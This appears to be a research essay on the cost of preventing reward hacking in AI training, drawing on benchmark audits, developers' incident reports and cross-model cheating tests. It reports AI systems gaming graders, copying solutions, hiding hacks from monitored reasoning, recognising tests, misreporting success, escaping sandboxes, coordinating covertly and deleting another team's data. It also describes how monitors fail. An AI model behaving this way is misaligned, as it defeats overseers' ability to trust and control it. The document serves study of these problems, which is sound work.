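The 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. ForkLog reports that about a fifth of the contractors at Labelbox, a company that supplies experts to AI labs, earn more than $90 an hour. At $100 an hour, the engineers would have cost about $40,000, which is $200 per flagged task or $55 per task across the whole set. This estimate excludes computing power and the researchers' time, and may also exclude an earlier round in which engineers revised 387 tasks.

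The developer also has to check that the model can sometimes solve the task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. For a hard task, the model may therefore have to make more than a hundred attempts before training starts. If it never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and the developer needs a person to solve it without seeing the answer.

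These checks mostly find tasks that reject good work. To find reward hacking, the developer has to read the attempts that scored well. Auriel, in *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, argues for reading them by eye. Zarov and colleagues reconstructed what the model had submitted in the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it actually did.

In one of their environments, the agent must write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. The best honest attempt scored 289. Another scored 1,247 because the agent had run an existing compiler on all the practice programs and stored the results in a table. The environment's designers had expected this and graded submissions on altered copies of the programs, but they had only renamed variables and changed the spacing. The agent built its table to ignore such changes, so it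 matched all 518 altered programs. Deeper changes, such as adding redundant parentheses, made the table fail 98.6 percent of the time. A complete fix requires new programs every time the grader runs.

Developers can catch some faults in training tasks without a capable model by submitting answers that do no work. In one graphics task, reporting an error was the correct response in 93 percent of the visible test cases of one kind. The three highest scores were about twice the best honest score, and a driver that always reported an error earned about 80 percent of each. Zarov and colleagues now check that empty, constant and always-failing answers score close to zero.

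After a repair, the developer has to test again, since the model may switch to another hack, as Alibaba's did. When Zarov and colleagues removed future fixes from the stored history of one set of coding tasks, 24 of 66 sessions in the next audit downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The researchers had audited the environments before training, but they still merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories during the run and audited again every one to three days. They don't report how many hours this took. Some repairs also blocked honest work.

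Other teams have met the same loopholes. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes the training of coding agents, reports that before the developers added defences, agents read the stored history in 4.6 to 20.5 percent of cases and edited test files in 2.4 to 19.4 percent. In another 2.5 percent of cases, the grader itself applied the reference solution, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work.

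### How many tasks are faulty

Interviews can establish typical prices and common complaints, but not how many tasks are faulty. Public audits can measure that, although they mostly cover coding benchmarks, the shared tests developers use to compare models.

SWE-bench Verified is an older benchmark of 500 coding tasks that people had already reviewed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that a second review of 138 of these tasks, with at least six engineers on each, found serious faults in 59.4 percent. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

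OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers judged 34.1 percent of the benchmark to be broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 27.4 percent broken.

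Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 66 percent of the same 731 tasks. Their count is higher partly because it includes many small changes to grading files. Only 56 tasks, or about 8 percent of the benchmark, had faults that could teach a model to cheat, because they gave away part of the solution or had tests that were too weak. OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of tasks, and its agents did so in 4.1 percent. Most of the other faults make a task reject correct answers.

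The 8 percent doesn't include cheating through the internet. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. Cutting off network access during the attempt closed this loophole for every task at once, so a common fault can be much cheaper to fix than dozens of rare ones.

Other audits of SWE-Bench Pro are less careful or less independent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's check of 100 random tasks, found that weak tests were the most common fault. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve found about a third of the attempts it reviewed were graded incorrectly, but Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark.

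Rajan's audits are more relevant to training because they include answers that developers had already used to train models. Of 873 answers that had passed their tests, 19.4 percent behaved differently from the reference solution in a situation the instructions described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as changes in formatting. A language model judged 6.9 percent of the answers to be wrong, and the figure ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 percent depending on how Rajan combined two models' verdicts. No person checked the verdicts. One wrong answer checked for the random numbers used in the test and looked up the expected results in a table it had written.

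| Audit | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks | 59.4% had serious faults |
| OpenAI | 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks | About 30% broken |
| Dan and colleagues | The same 731 tasks | 66% repaired or removed, about 8% for leaks or weak tests |
| Rajan, weaker attacker | 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 22.4% accepted an answer that behaved differently from the reference |
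| Rajan, stronger attacker | The same 49 tasks | 57.8% accepted one |
| Rajan | 873 rewarded training answers | 6.9% wrong |
| Rajan | 485 rewarded answers from a second training set | 5.4% wrong |
| Rajan | 384 rewarded answers from a third training set | 2.3% wrong |

Rajan tested the same tasks with two attackers, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the newer model could exploit more than twice as many, which suggests that an audit goes out of date. Both attackers saw part of the reference solution, which a model in training would not. Without it, the newer model succeeded on 32 percent of the tasks. Kourabi and Patel say that developers buy copied websites once and reuse them for later models, so a developer would have to keep checking environments it already owns.

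These audits suggest that roughly 300 of every 1,000 unchecked coding tasks have a serious fault, and that 40 to 90 of them have tests weak enough to reward incomplete work. In the training data, between 2 and 7 percent of rewarded answers were wrong. Anthropic has reported problems in over 10 percent of its production environments, but companies differ in what they count as a problem.

### What checking would cost at scale

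For coding tasks, checking appears to cost much less than the waste it prevents. Mechanize estimates that training on the 89 tasks Dan and colleagues discarded would have used about $214,000 of computing power, roughly five times the estimated $40,000 cost of the engineers. Checking rewarded answers can cost even less. Rajan spent $45.88 on model fees to write the comparisons for the 873 training answers, or about five cents each.

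Finding enough people to check training tasks may be harder than paying them. According to Kourabi and Patel, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. At the rate Dan and colleagues worked, checking them all would take about 13,600 hours and cost about $1.4 million, which is little compared with a $1 billion budget. But finishing in a month would take about 85 full-time engineers, and the founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed said supervising such people is the hard part. A developer in a hurry might therefore skip checks it could easily afford.

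These estimates depend on having a reference solution and tests that a computer can run. The interviewees expected the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, where an error may be harder to define. Large open-ended projects also take a lot of work to secure. For tasks that ask for a program written from scratch in Rust, Zarov and colleagues had to control the whole build process, because one agent's "Rust" server started another server written in Python. They describe their model as well behind the frontier, and a stronger one would probably have found more to exploit.

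## Developers' own reports: rollbacks, freezes, pauses and monitoring bills

Contractors' prices show the cost of checking a task, but not what a frontier developer loses when a faulty one gets into training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published information about such losses between August and November 2026. Much of it concerns models that broke into real computer systems during testing, so a reader has to separate the cost of removing reward hacking from the cost of keeping models contained.

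### Three days lost in February

In February 2026, while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, it noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model had started doing this on tasks that didn't. It had also learned to pile disclaimers and caveats onto its answers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training. It lost three days of the run.

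Both habits seem aimed at a grader's judgement, and neither involves tampering with a test, so a check for altered files like the one in *Countdown-Code* would have found nothing.

Anthropic doesn't say what the three days cost, but a rough estimate can be made from the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. If a large training run uses a tenth of such a budget while it lasts, three days would cost about $16 million. At the $55 per task estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, the same money would pay engineers to check about 280,000 tasks. Checking in advance looks much cheaper, although it might not have caught these faults, which Anthropic noticed only after the model had learned to exploit them.

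How much work a developer loses by rolling back depends heavily on how early it notices the reward hacking. Anthropic didn't detect reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, until late in training, when going back to a clean copy would have meant discarding far more work than it would have earlier.

### A month without changes

After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic expanded its monitoring from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment, before and during training. But by spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and new hacks and misconfigurations appeared faster than staff could remove them.

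Anthropic also found that in a fraction of runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because doing so could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The cause was several misconfigurations in the software that runs the environments, where messy code had built up over time.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the software and introduced a specification that every environment and reward must now meet. Meanwhile, the staff responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix and allowed them back only after repairs and a new certification.

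The 10 percent includes broken tasks and misconfiguration as well as reward hacking, and Anthropic doesn't give separate figures. In SWE-Bench Pro, only about one in nine faulty tasks had a fault that could teach a model to cheat. At that ratio, about 1 percent of Anthropic's environments would have been hackable. The true share is probably higher, since Anthropic was looking specifically for hacking, but it clearly used the freeze to fix other problems too.

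Some faulty environments stayed in training because human reviewers wrongly dismissed the automated flags as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that false alarms make up a larger share of flags as faults become rarer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and the monitor catches 80 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the sound ones. Reviewers then see 80 real faults and 45 false alarms. If repairs reduce the number of faulty environments to 20, reviewers see 16 real faults and 49 false alarms. About three in four flags are now wrong, and a busy reviewer will be tempted to dismiss the real faults too.

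Reviewers therefore have to check more flags to find each remaining fault as the collection gets cleaner. In this example, they check about 1.6 flags per real fault in the first round and about 4 in the second. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, which will catch more faults but also slow each review.

### Looking for a delay

The freeze might have delayed Anthropic's next model by up to about a month, but the company's release dates show no obvious gap. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, soon after the freeze would have ended. By September, its production models also included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's assessment of its security incidents.

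This is only weak evidence that the freeze caused no delay. Anthropic hasn't said when it planned to release the June model, which might have come out in May without the freeze. It also hasn't said whether training continued during the freeze. Training could have continued on environments that had already passed review, in which case the freeze would have meant a month without new material. If the June model had finished most of its training before April, any delay would have affected a later model.

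Even a visible delay would be hard to attribute to reward hacking, because Anthropic began a company-wide security effort, also in early April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from training to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic said it began the effort because Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers and its own staff were using many more autonomous agents.

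The freeze could also have saved time. Preventing ten rollbacks like February's, or one discovery as late as the one with Sonnet 3.7, would make up for the month spent on repairs.

Anthropic suspects that the work also prevented more serious incidents. Its main evidence is the bad behavior of the model it deliberately trained on 80 hackable environments. But the freeze did not prevent all incidents. In the summer, Anthropic disclosed four in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during security tests, and at least one involved a model released after the freeze.

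In August, Anthropic suggested that remaining faults in its environments had contributed to these incidents. Its September assessment gives this idea less support. Investigators found no single cause for one of the main problems, Claude Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence that its target was real. If the environments had been rewarding this reasoning, it should have become more common during training, but it did not. Adding environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced it.

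The incidents also led Anthropic to pause its higher-risk environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect escape attempts. Most training had resumed by August 31, although some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems where models work (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). The purpose was containment, but manual reviews may well find hackable graders too.

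### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the agents had been working together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff apparently didn't know about.

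OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI had first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. When the report was published, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. A significant amount of work involving Astra, an upcoming model, was also on hold until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems.

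In the post, the phrase "great cost and delays to frontier research" refers to the work of securing research environments, such as isolating code that models write and blocking routes to the internet. OpenAI discusses reward hacking separately, in a passage about alignment, where it describes improving the models that assign rewards and training against behaviour that exploits graders. It doesn't say what either costs.

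OpenAI also paused because it had evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Forlini reports that this policy had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. OpenAI might therefore have paused even if none of its training tasks had been hackable.

The delay to Astra itself was short. OpenAI said on August 7 that it was slowing the release. Its *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards for release. By September 11, five weeks after the August announcement, Astra was on the market, and Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that heavy use was straining OpenAI's computing capacity. The pause may have delayed Astra's successors more, especially the model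 that OpenAI planned to produce with its largest run, but OpenAI gives no dates for those.

OpenAI paused training again in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* traces the pause to September 20, when an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the model was working on an information-retrieval task and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

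This pause lasted until October 1 and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI decided not to restart the run in which the escape happened, but to begin a new one with more alignment work, although 千龙网 reports that the training reward already penalised such escapes.

A developer could lose far more by abandoning a run than by pausing it. During a pause, it can use its chips for smaller experiments or to serve customers, so it mainly loses time. When it abandons a run, it also loses the computing power already used. Anthropic limited this loss to three days in February because it had a saved copy from before the problem began. OpenAI hasn't said how long its abandoned run had been going, so it could have lost anywhere from a few days' work to several months'.

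After the September escape, OpenAI made some of its restrictions permanent. In October, Campbell (2026) reported the new rule in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the wider system, which can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI introduced the internet ban to contain its models, but the ban should also prevent some reward hacking, since a model with no connection can't download a reference solution from GitHub. Alibaba had decided against a complete block because it would interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI now has to supply software packages and documentation some other way, such as stored copies, or do without the tasks that need them.

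OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would add staff time to every large run, whether or not anyone finds a fault.

### What 20 percent buys

OpenAI estimates in its August post that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference being monitored. Inference here means running the model to produce its attempts, not updating it afterwards.

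If monitoring makes each episode cost 1.2 times as much, a fixed budget covers 1/1.2, or 83 percent, as many episodes, a drop of about 17 percent. Alternatively, the developer could generate the same number of episodes on the same chips by extending a 60-day run to 72 days.

The loss is smaller as a share of the whole training budget, because some of that budget goes on updating the model. If generating episodes takes up a share g of the computing, the number of episodes falls to

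1 / (1 + 0.2g)

of what it was. If g is three-quarters, the developer gets 13 percent fewer episodes, and if it is half, 9 percent fewer. OpenAI also says that the overhead varies substantially between kinds of work, so 17 percent is a guide to the typical loss where monitoring applies, not a measurement of any particular run.

Having a large language model read every attempt, as Wong and colleagues did, would probably cost more than this. OpenAI keeps the cost down by monitoring in stages. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

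The expensive investigators review only what the cheap classifiers pass on. If the classifiers catch 51 percent of hacks, as the standard probe did in Wong and colleagues' coding task, the system can't catch more than 51 percent, however good the investigators are. OpenAI's classifiers may be much better, but the company publishes neither their catch rate nor their false alarm rate.

The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model that redefines run_tests() inside its own workspace might do none of these, so OpenAI could spend the full 20 percent on monitoring and still train on hacked episodes. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation involving tools, for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. The requirement doesn't cover training on math problems without tools, where a model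 can still exploit a weak grader.

Having the classifiers check for reward hacking too might be cheap, since they already inspect every token, but the cost would depend on how often they flagged an episode. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifiers add 5 percent to the cost of an episode and that investigating a flagged episode costs as much as generating it. If they flag 15 percent of episodes, the overhead is 20 percent. If hacking is common and they flag 30 percent, it is 35 percent. Monitoring for hacks would therefore cost most early on, before the developer has repaired its worst environments.

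False alarms can also cause delays, which the 20 percent doesn't include. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A monitor that raises one false alarm a week could interrupt a long run many times.

### Google's misapplied penalty

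Punishing a model for what it writes about cheating would be much cheaper than paying investigators to study its actions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google did this by mistake in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it.

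*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, says that over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

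Together, these figures show what a developer reading the model's reasoning would have missed. Suppose the model begins with 1,000 hacks, of which 888 are mentioned in its reasoning and 112 are not. If the number of hacks rises in line with the features in the solutions, there are 1,260 at the end, of which about 800 are mentioned and about 460 are not. Mentioned hacks have fallen by a tenth, while unmentioned ones have quadrupled. A developer who tracked only the words would have reported a 61 percent improvement while hacking was getting worse.

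In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as much at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop discussing it. But the penalty was tested in only one small run, and hacking could have increased for other reasons, since it often becomes more common when a loophole stays open.

Google gives the case as an example of why it avoids penalising a model's reasoning. Anthropic faced the same risk when it accidentally trained on chains of thought, and it used part of the April freeze to prevent a repeat. Anthropic also made changes to avoid rewarding models for evading the escape classifier in its training environments.

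A developer that refuses to penalise a model's reasoning gives up an easy way to make hacking appear to decline, and has to find cheats by examining what the model did. OpenAI faces the same choice, because its investigators also read models' reasoning. Forlini reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

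Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't make it reliable, however. Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the Claude Mythos 5 incident, and those that read the model's reasoning after the event failed to catch the incident. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated that claim as true.

### The costs by purpose

The next table sorts the reported costs by their main purpose. "Containment" means keeping a model inside its assigned workspace, detecting escapes and investigating them. "General security" means protecting the company's systems, staff accounts and data from any attacker.

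| Developer and measure | Reported size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: rollback, February | Three days of training | Removing hacks |
| Anthropic: freeze on environment changes, from April | About a month | Removing hacks, along with broken tasks and software faults |
| Anthropic: environments withdrawn for repair | Over 10% of the production mix | Removing hacks, along with broken tasks and misconfiguration |
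| Anthropic: staff moved to security, reliability and privacy | About 150 product engineers, plus some researchers | General security |
| Anthropic: pause of high-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Containment |
| Anthropic: search for further incidents | About 481 million transcripts | Containment |
| OpenAI: pause of reinforcement learning, summer | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Containment, with some alignment work |
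| OpenAI: rebuilding research systems | "Great cost", no figure | Containment and general security |
| OpenAI: continuous monitoring | About 20% of the inference computing monitored | Containment |
| OpenAI: investigation of the Hugging Face attack | $4 million to $15 million in computing, by outside estimates | Containment |
| OpenAI: pause of training and evaluation, September 20 to October 1 | 11 days and one abandoned run | Containment |
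| OpenAI: better reward models and training against exploits | No figure | Removing hacks |
| Google: keeping penalties off the model's reasoning | No figure | Removing hacks without hiding them |

Only Anthropic gives figures for removing reward hacking, and its two largest figures also include other repairs. OpenAI's figures are all for containment. Adding up the whole table would therefore greatly overstate the resources needed to keep reward hacking out of training.

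The categories overlap in their effects. Cutting off internet access removes a way to cheat, and a model that has learned to cheat less may be less likely to break out. If Anthropic is right that hackable environments contribute to escapes, some containment spending is a result of earlier reward hacking, and a developer that spent more on sound environments might spend less on investigations and pauses. The evidence for this comes mostly from the deliberately misaligned model, so it's too early to put a figure on the overlap.

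### Omissions and motives

All three accounts lack the numbers needed to calculate the cost of a pause or a freeze. Anthropic does not give the length of the Mythos Preview run, the number of environments in its production mix, or the hours staff spent repairing them. OpenAI gives a percentage for monitoring but not the amount of computing it applies to. Google describes a mistake in a small run but does not say how much it spends on preventing hacking in its main runs.

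These accounts also don't compare true performance before and after the repairs. Anthropic could have trained two copies of a small model, one on the old production mix and one on the repaired mix, then tested both with the loopholes closed. If it did, it hasn't published the result. Its month of repairs might have made the model better at programming, worse or no different, and each outcome would affect Anthropic's competitiveness very differently.

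Companies have reason to stress the cost of safety, since a high cost makes their commitment to it look more serious. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in September that the company's shift towards safety would have a cost. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought the cost was worthwhile to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly.

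On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for AI companies. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the post, OpenAI says its pause puts it at a competitive disadvantage and argues that a developer holding back alone can fall behind. That is plausible, but a company asking for rules that bind its rivals benefits from the claim. Anthropic's August post also called for coordinated pacing of AI development.

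Siddiqui reports that in September, while OpenAI's leaders were discussing a voluntary slowdown, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. Pausing training would have cost OpenAI less than usual if it could use some of its training chips to serve customers. The report doesn't show that the shortage caused the pause.

Companies also have reasons to play down problems. On August 19, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, so its pause had probably already begun when it spoke to Axios.

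A developer's first account of an incident can also be wrong without any intent to mislead. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude had apparently believed its targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong, after finding that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence that the targets were real. The first account had relied on what Claude wrote in its reasoning, and Anthropic had rushed to publish it.

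Anthropic has since given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR's task is to investigate the incidents, not to audit what Anthropic spends on preventing reward hacking.

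## Tests of released models: whether those that cheat less are weaker

Developers haven't published their models' true performance before and after removing reward hacking, but outsiders can compare released models. If preventing reward hacking greatly reduces capability, the models that cheat least should tend to be weaker than their rivals.

At the end of 2026, the two strongest public models were among those that cheated least. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security flaws, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1. The tracker's reward hacking test covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one example,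 an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The tracker is the source for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models in this table, and Faisal for the rest.

| Model | Developer | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
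| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index of capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models top the index. In Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hacking rate, and Fable 5.2 tied for fifth-lowest. Cheating on the benchmarks would mostly inflate the scores of models that cheat more, so it probably doesn't explain why these two have the highest scores.

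The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller gaps could be. Gray Swan made at least 125 runs per model, so 0.8 percent might be a single hacked run. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 goes from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score.

### Other explanations for the ranking

A developer with a large budget can prevent cheating and still produce the strongest model. Suppose, with invented figures, that its model would score 170 on the index without prevention and 166 with it. A rival with less to spend ignores cheating and scores 158. The cleaner model leads by 8 points even though prevention made it weaker. The ranking therefore shows only that prevention doesn't weaken models enough to cancel the leaders' other advantages.

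A rich parent company doesn't guarantee a low cheating rate, however. Google's models cheated more than the leaders. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Nvidia and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot among the makers of open-weight models that did badly.

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the difference in budgets. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent with Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5. Google's fell from 62.8 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0 percent with Gemini 4 Neon, but Flash is a line of smaller, faster models, so some of that difference may come from size. A newer model also benefits from its developer's other improvements, which could hide a loss in capability caused by preventing reward hacking.

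Strength itself might also reduce cheating, because cheating helps most on tasks that a model rarely solves honestly, and a strong model has fewer of those. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Gray Swan's scenarios may be easy enough for GPT-6.2 Astra that it has little to gain from a shortcut.

But GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was strong and cheated often. In June, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for Sol than for any other public model it had tested with its usual agent software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Sol scored 162 on Epoch's index, close behind Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra (166).

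OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A four-point gain in capability seems unlikely to explain such a change, so OpenAI probably trained the newer model differently.

OpenAI also did this quickly. Astra was on the market eleven weeks after METR published its report on Sol, although OpenAI may have started work on the problem earlier. It had paused some of its training for two of those weeks. If the improvement is real, OpenAI greatly reduced cheating while making its model stronger. This is better evidence against a large unavoidable cost than the ranking, because it compares two models from the same company only months apart.

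However, OpenAI designed this test itself, after its models attacked Hugging Face, and it could have trained Astra on similar tasks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents developers from training on the exact scenarios but not on similar ones. Such training would do no harm if the good behaviour carried over to real work, but it could make the test a poor guide to other kinds of cheating.

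Gray Swan's other results suggest that developers do best on the problems they have worked on most. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with them, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

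### Models that recognise a test

A model could also score well by noticing that it is being tested. The best evidence of this is a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which used a task built to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

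On HoneyBench, a set of such tasks that peralice is helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. Gray Swan had given the two models identical scores. Some of the Fable attempts that the grader flagged as cheating looked honest at first, but the model had said its solution used different numbers from the ones in its code.

Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from Terminal-Bench, a public test of agents that work through a command line. The task's grader had known flaws, but nobody had designed the task as a trap. This led peralice to suspect that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at recognising obvious traps. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

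METR had anticipated this problem in its report on Sol. It found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less cheating. Training can hide hacks instead of removing them, as happened when Google misapplied a penalty.

Agents doing real work have less reason to suspect they are being tested. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with weaker models in this way would be more convincing than any of the tests above, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

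### Evidence from earlier models

The UK government's AI Security Institute compared five models on cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results from 475 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
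| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models searched the web for answers, got around the limits of their sandboxes and probed the software running the test. The institute later asked them about this behaviour, and less than half the time they called it wrong, so a developer can't just ask the model instead of using a monitor.

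With 475 runs, a rate near 12 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points, too wide to rank the three OpenAI models, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. These results give no sign that models that cheat less are weaker. OpenAI's rate didn't rise or fall steadily from version to version, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Claude Mythos outperformed Sol in METR's tests when METR counted Sol's cheating as failure.

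According to 茄子 (2026), in the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告*, the institute thinks cheating depends largely on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on how capable a model is. If so, developers have some control over cheating without building a weaker model.

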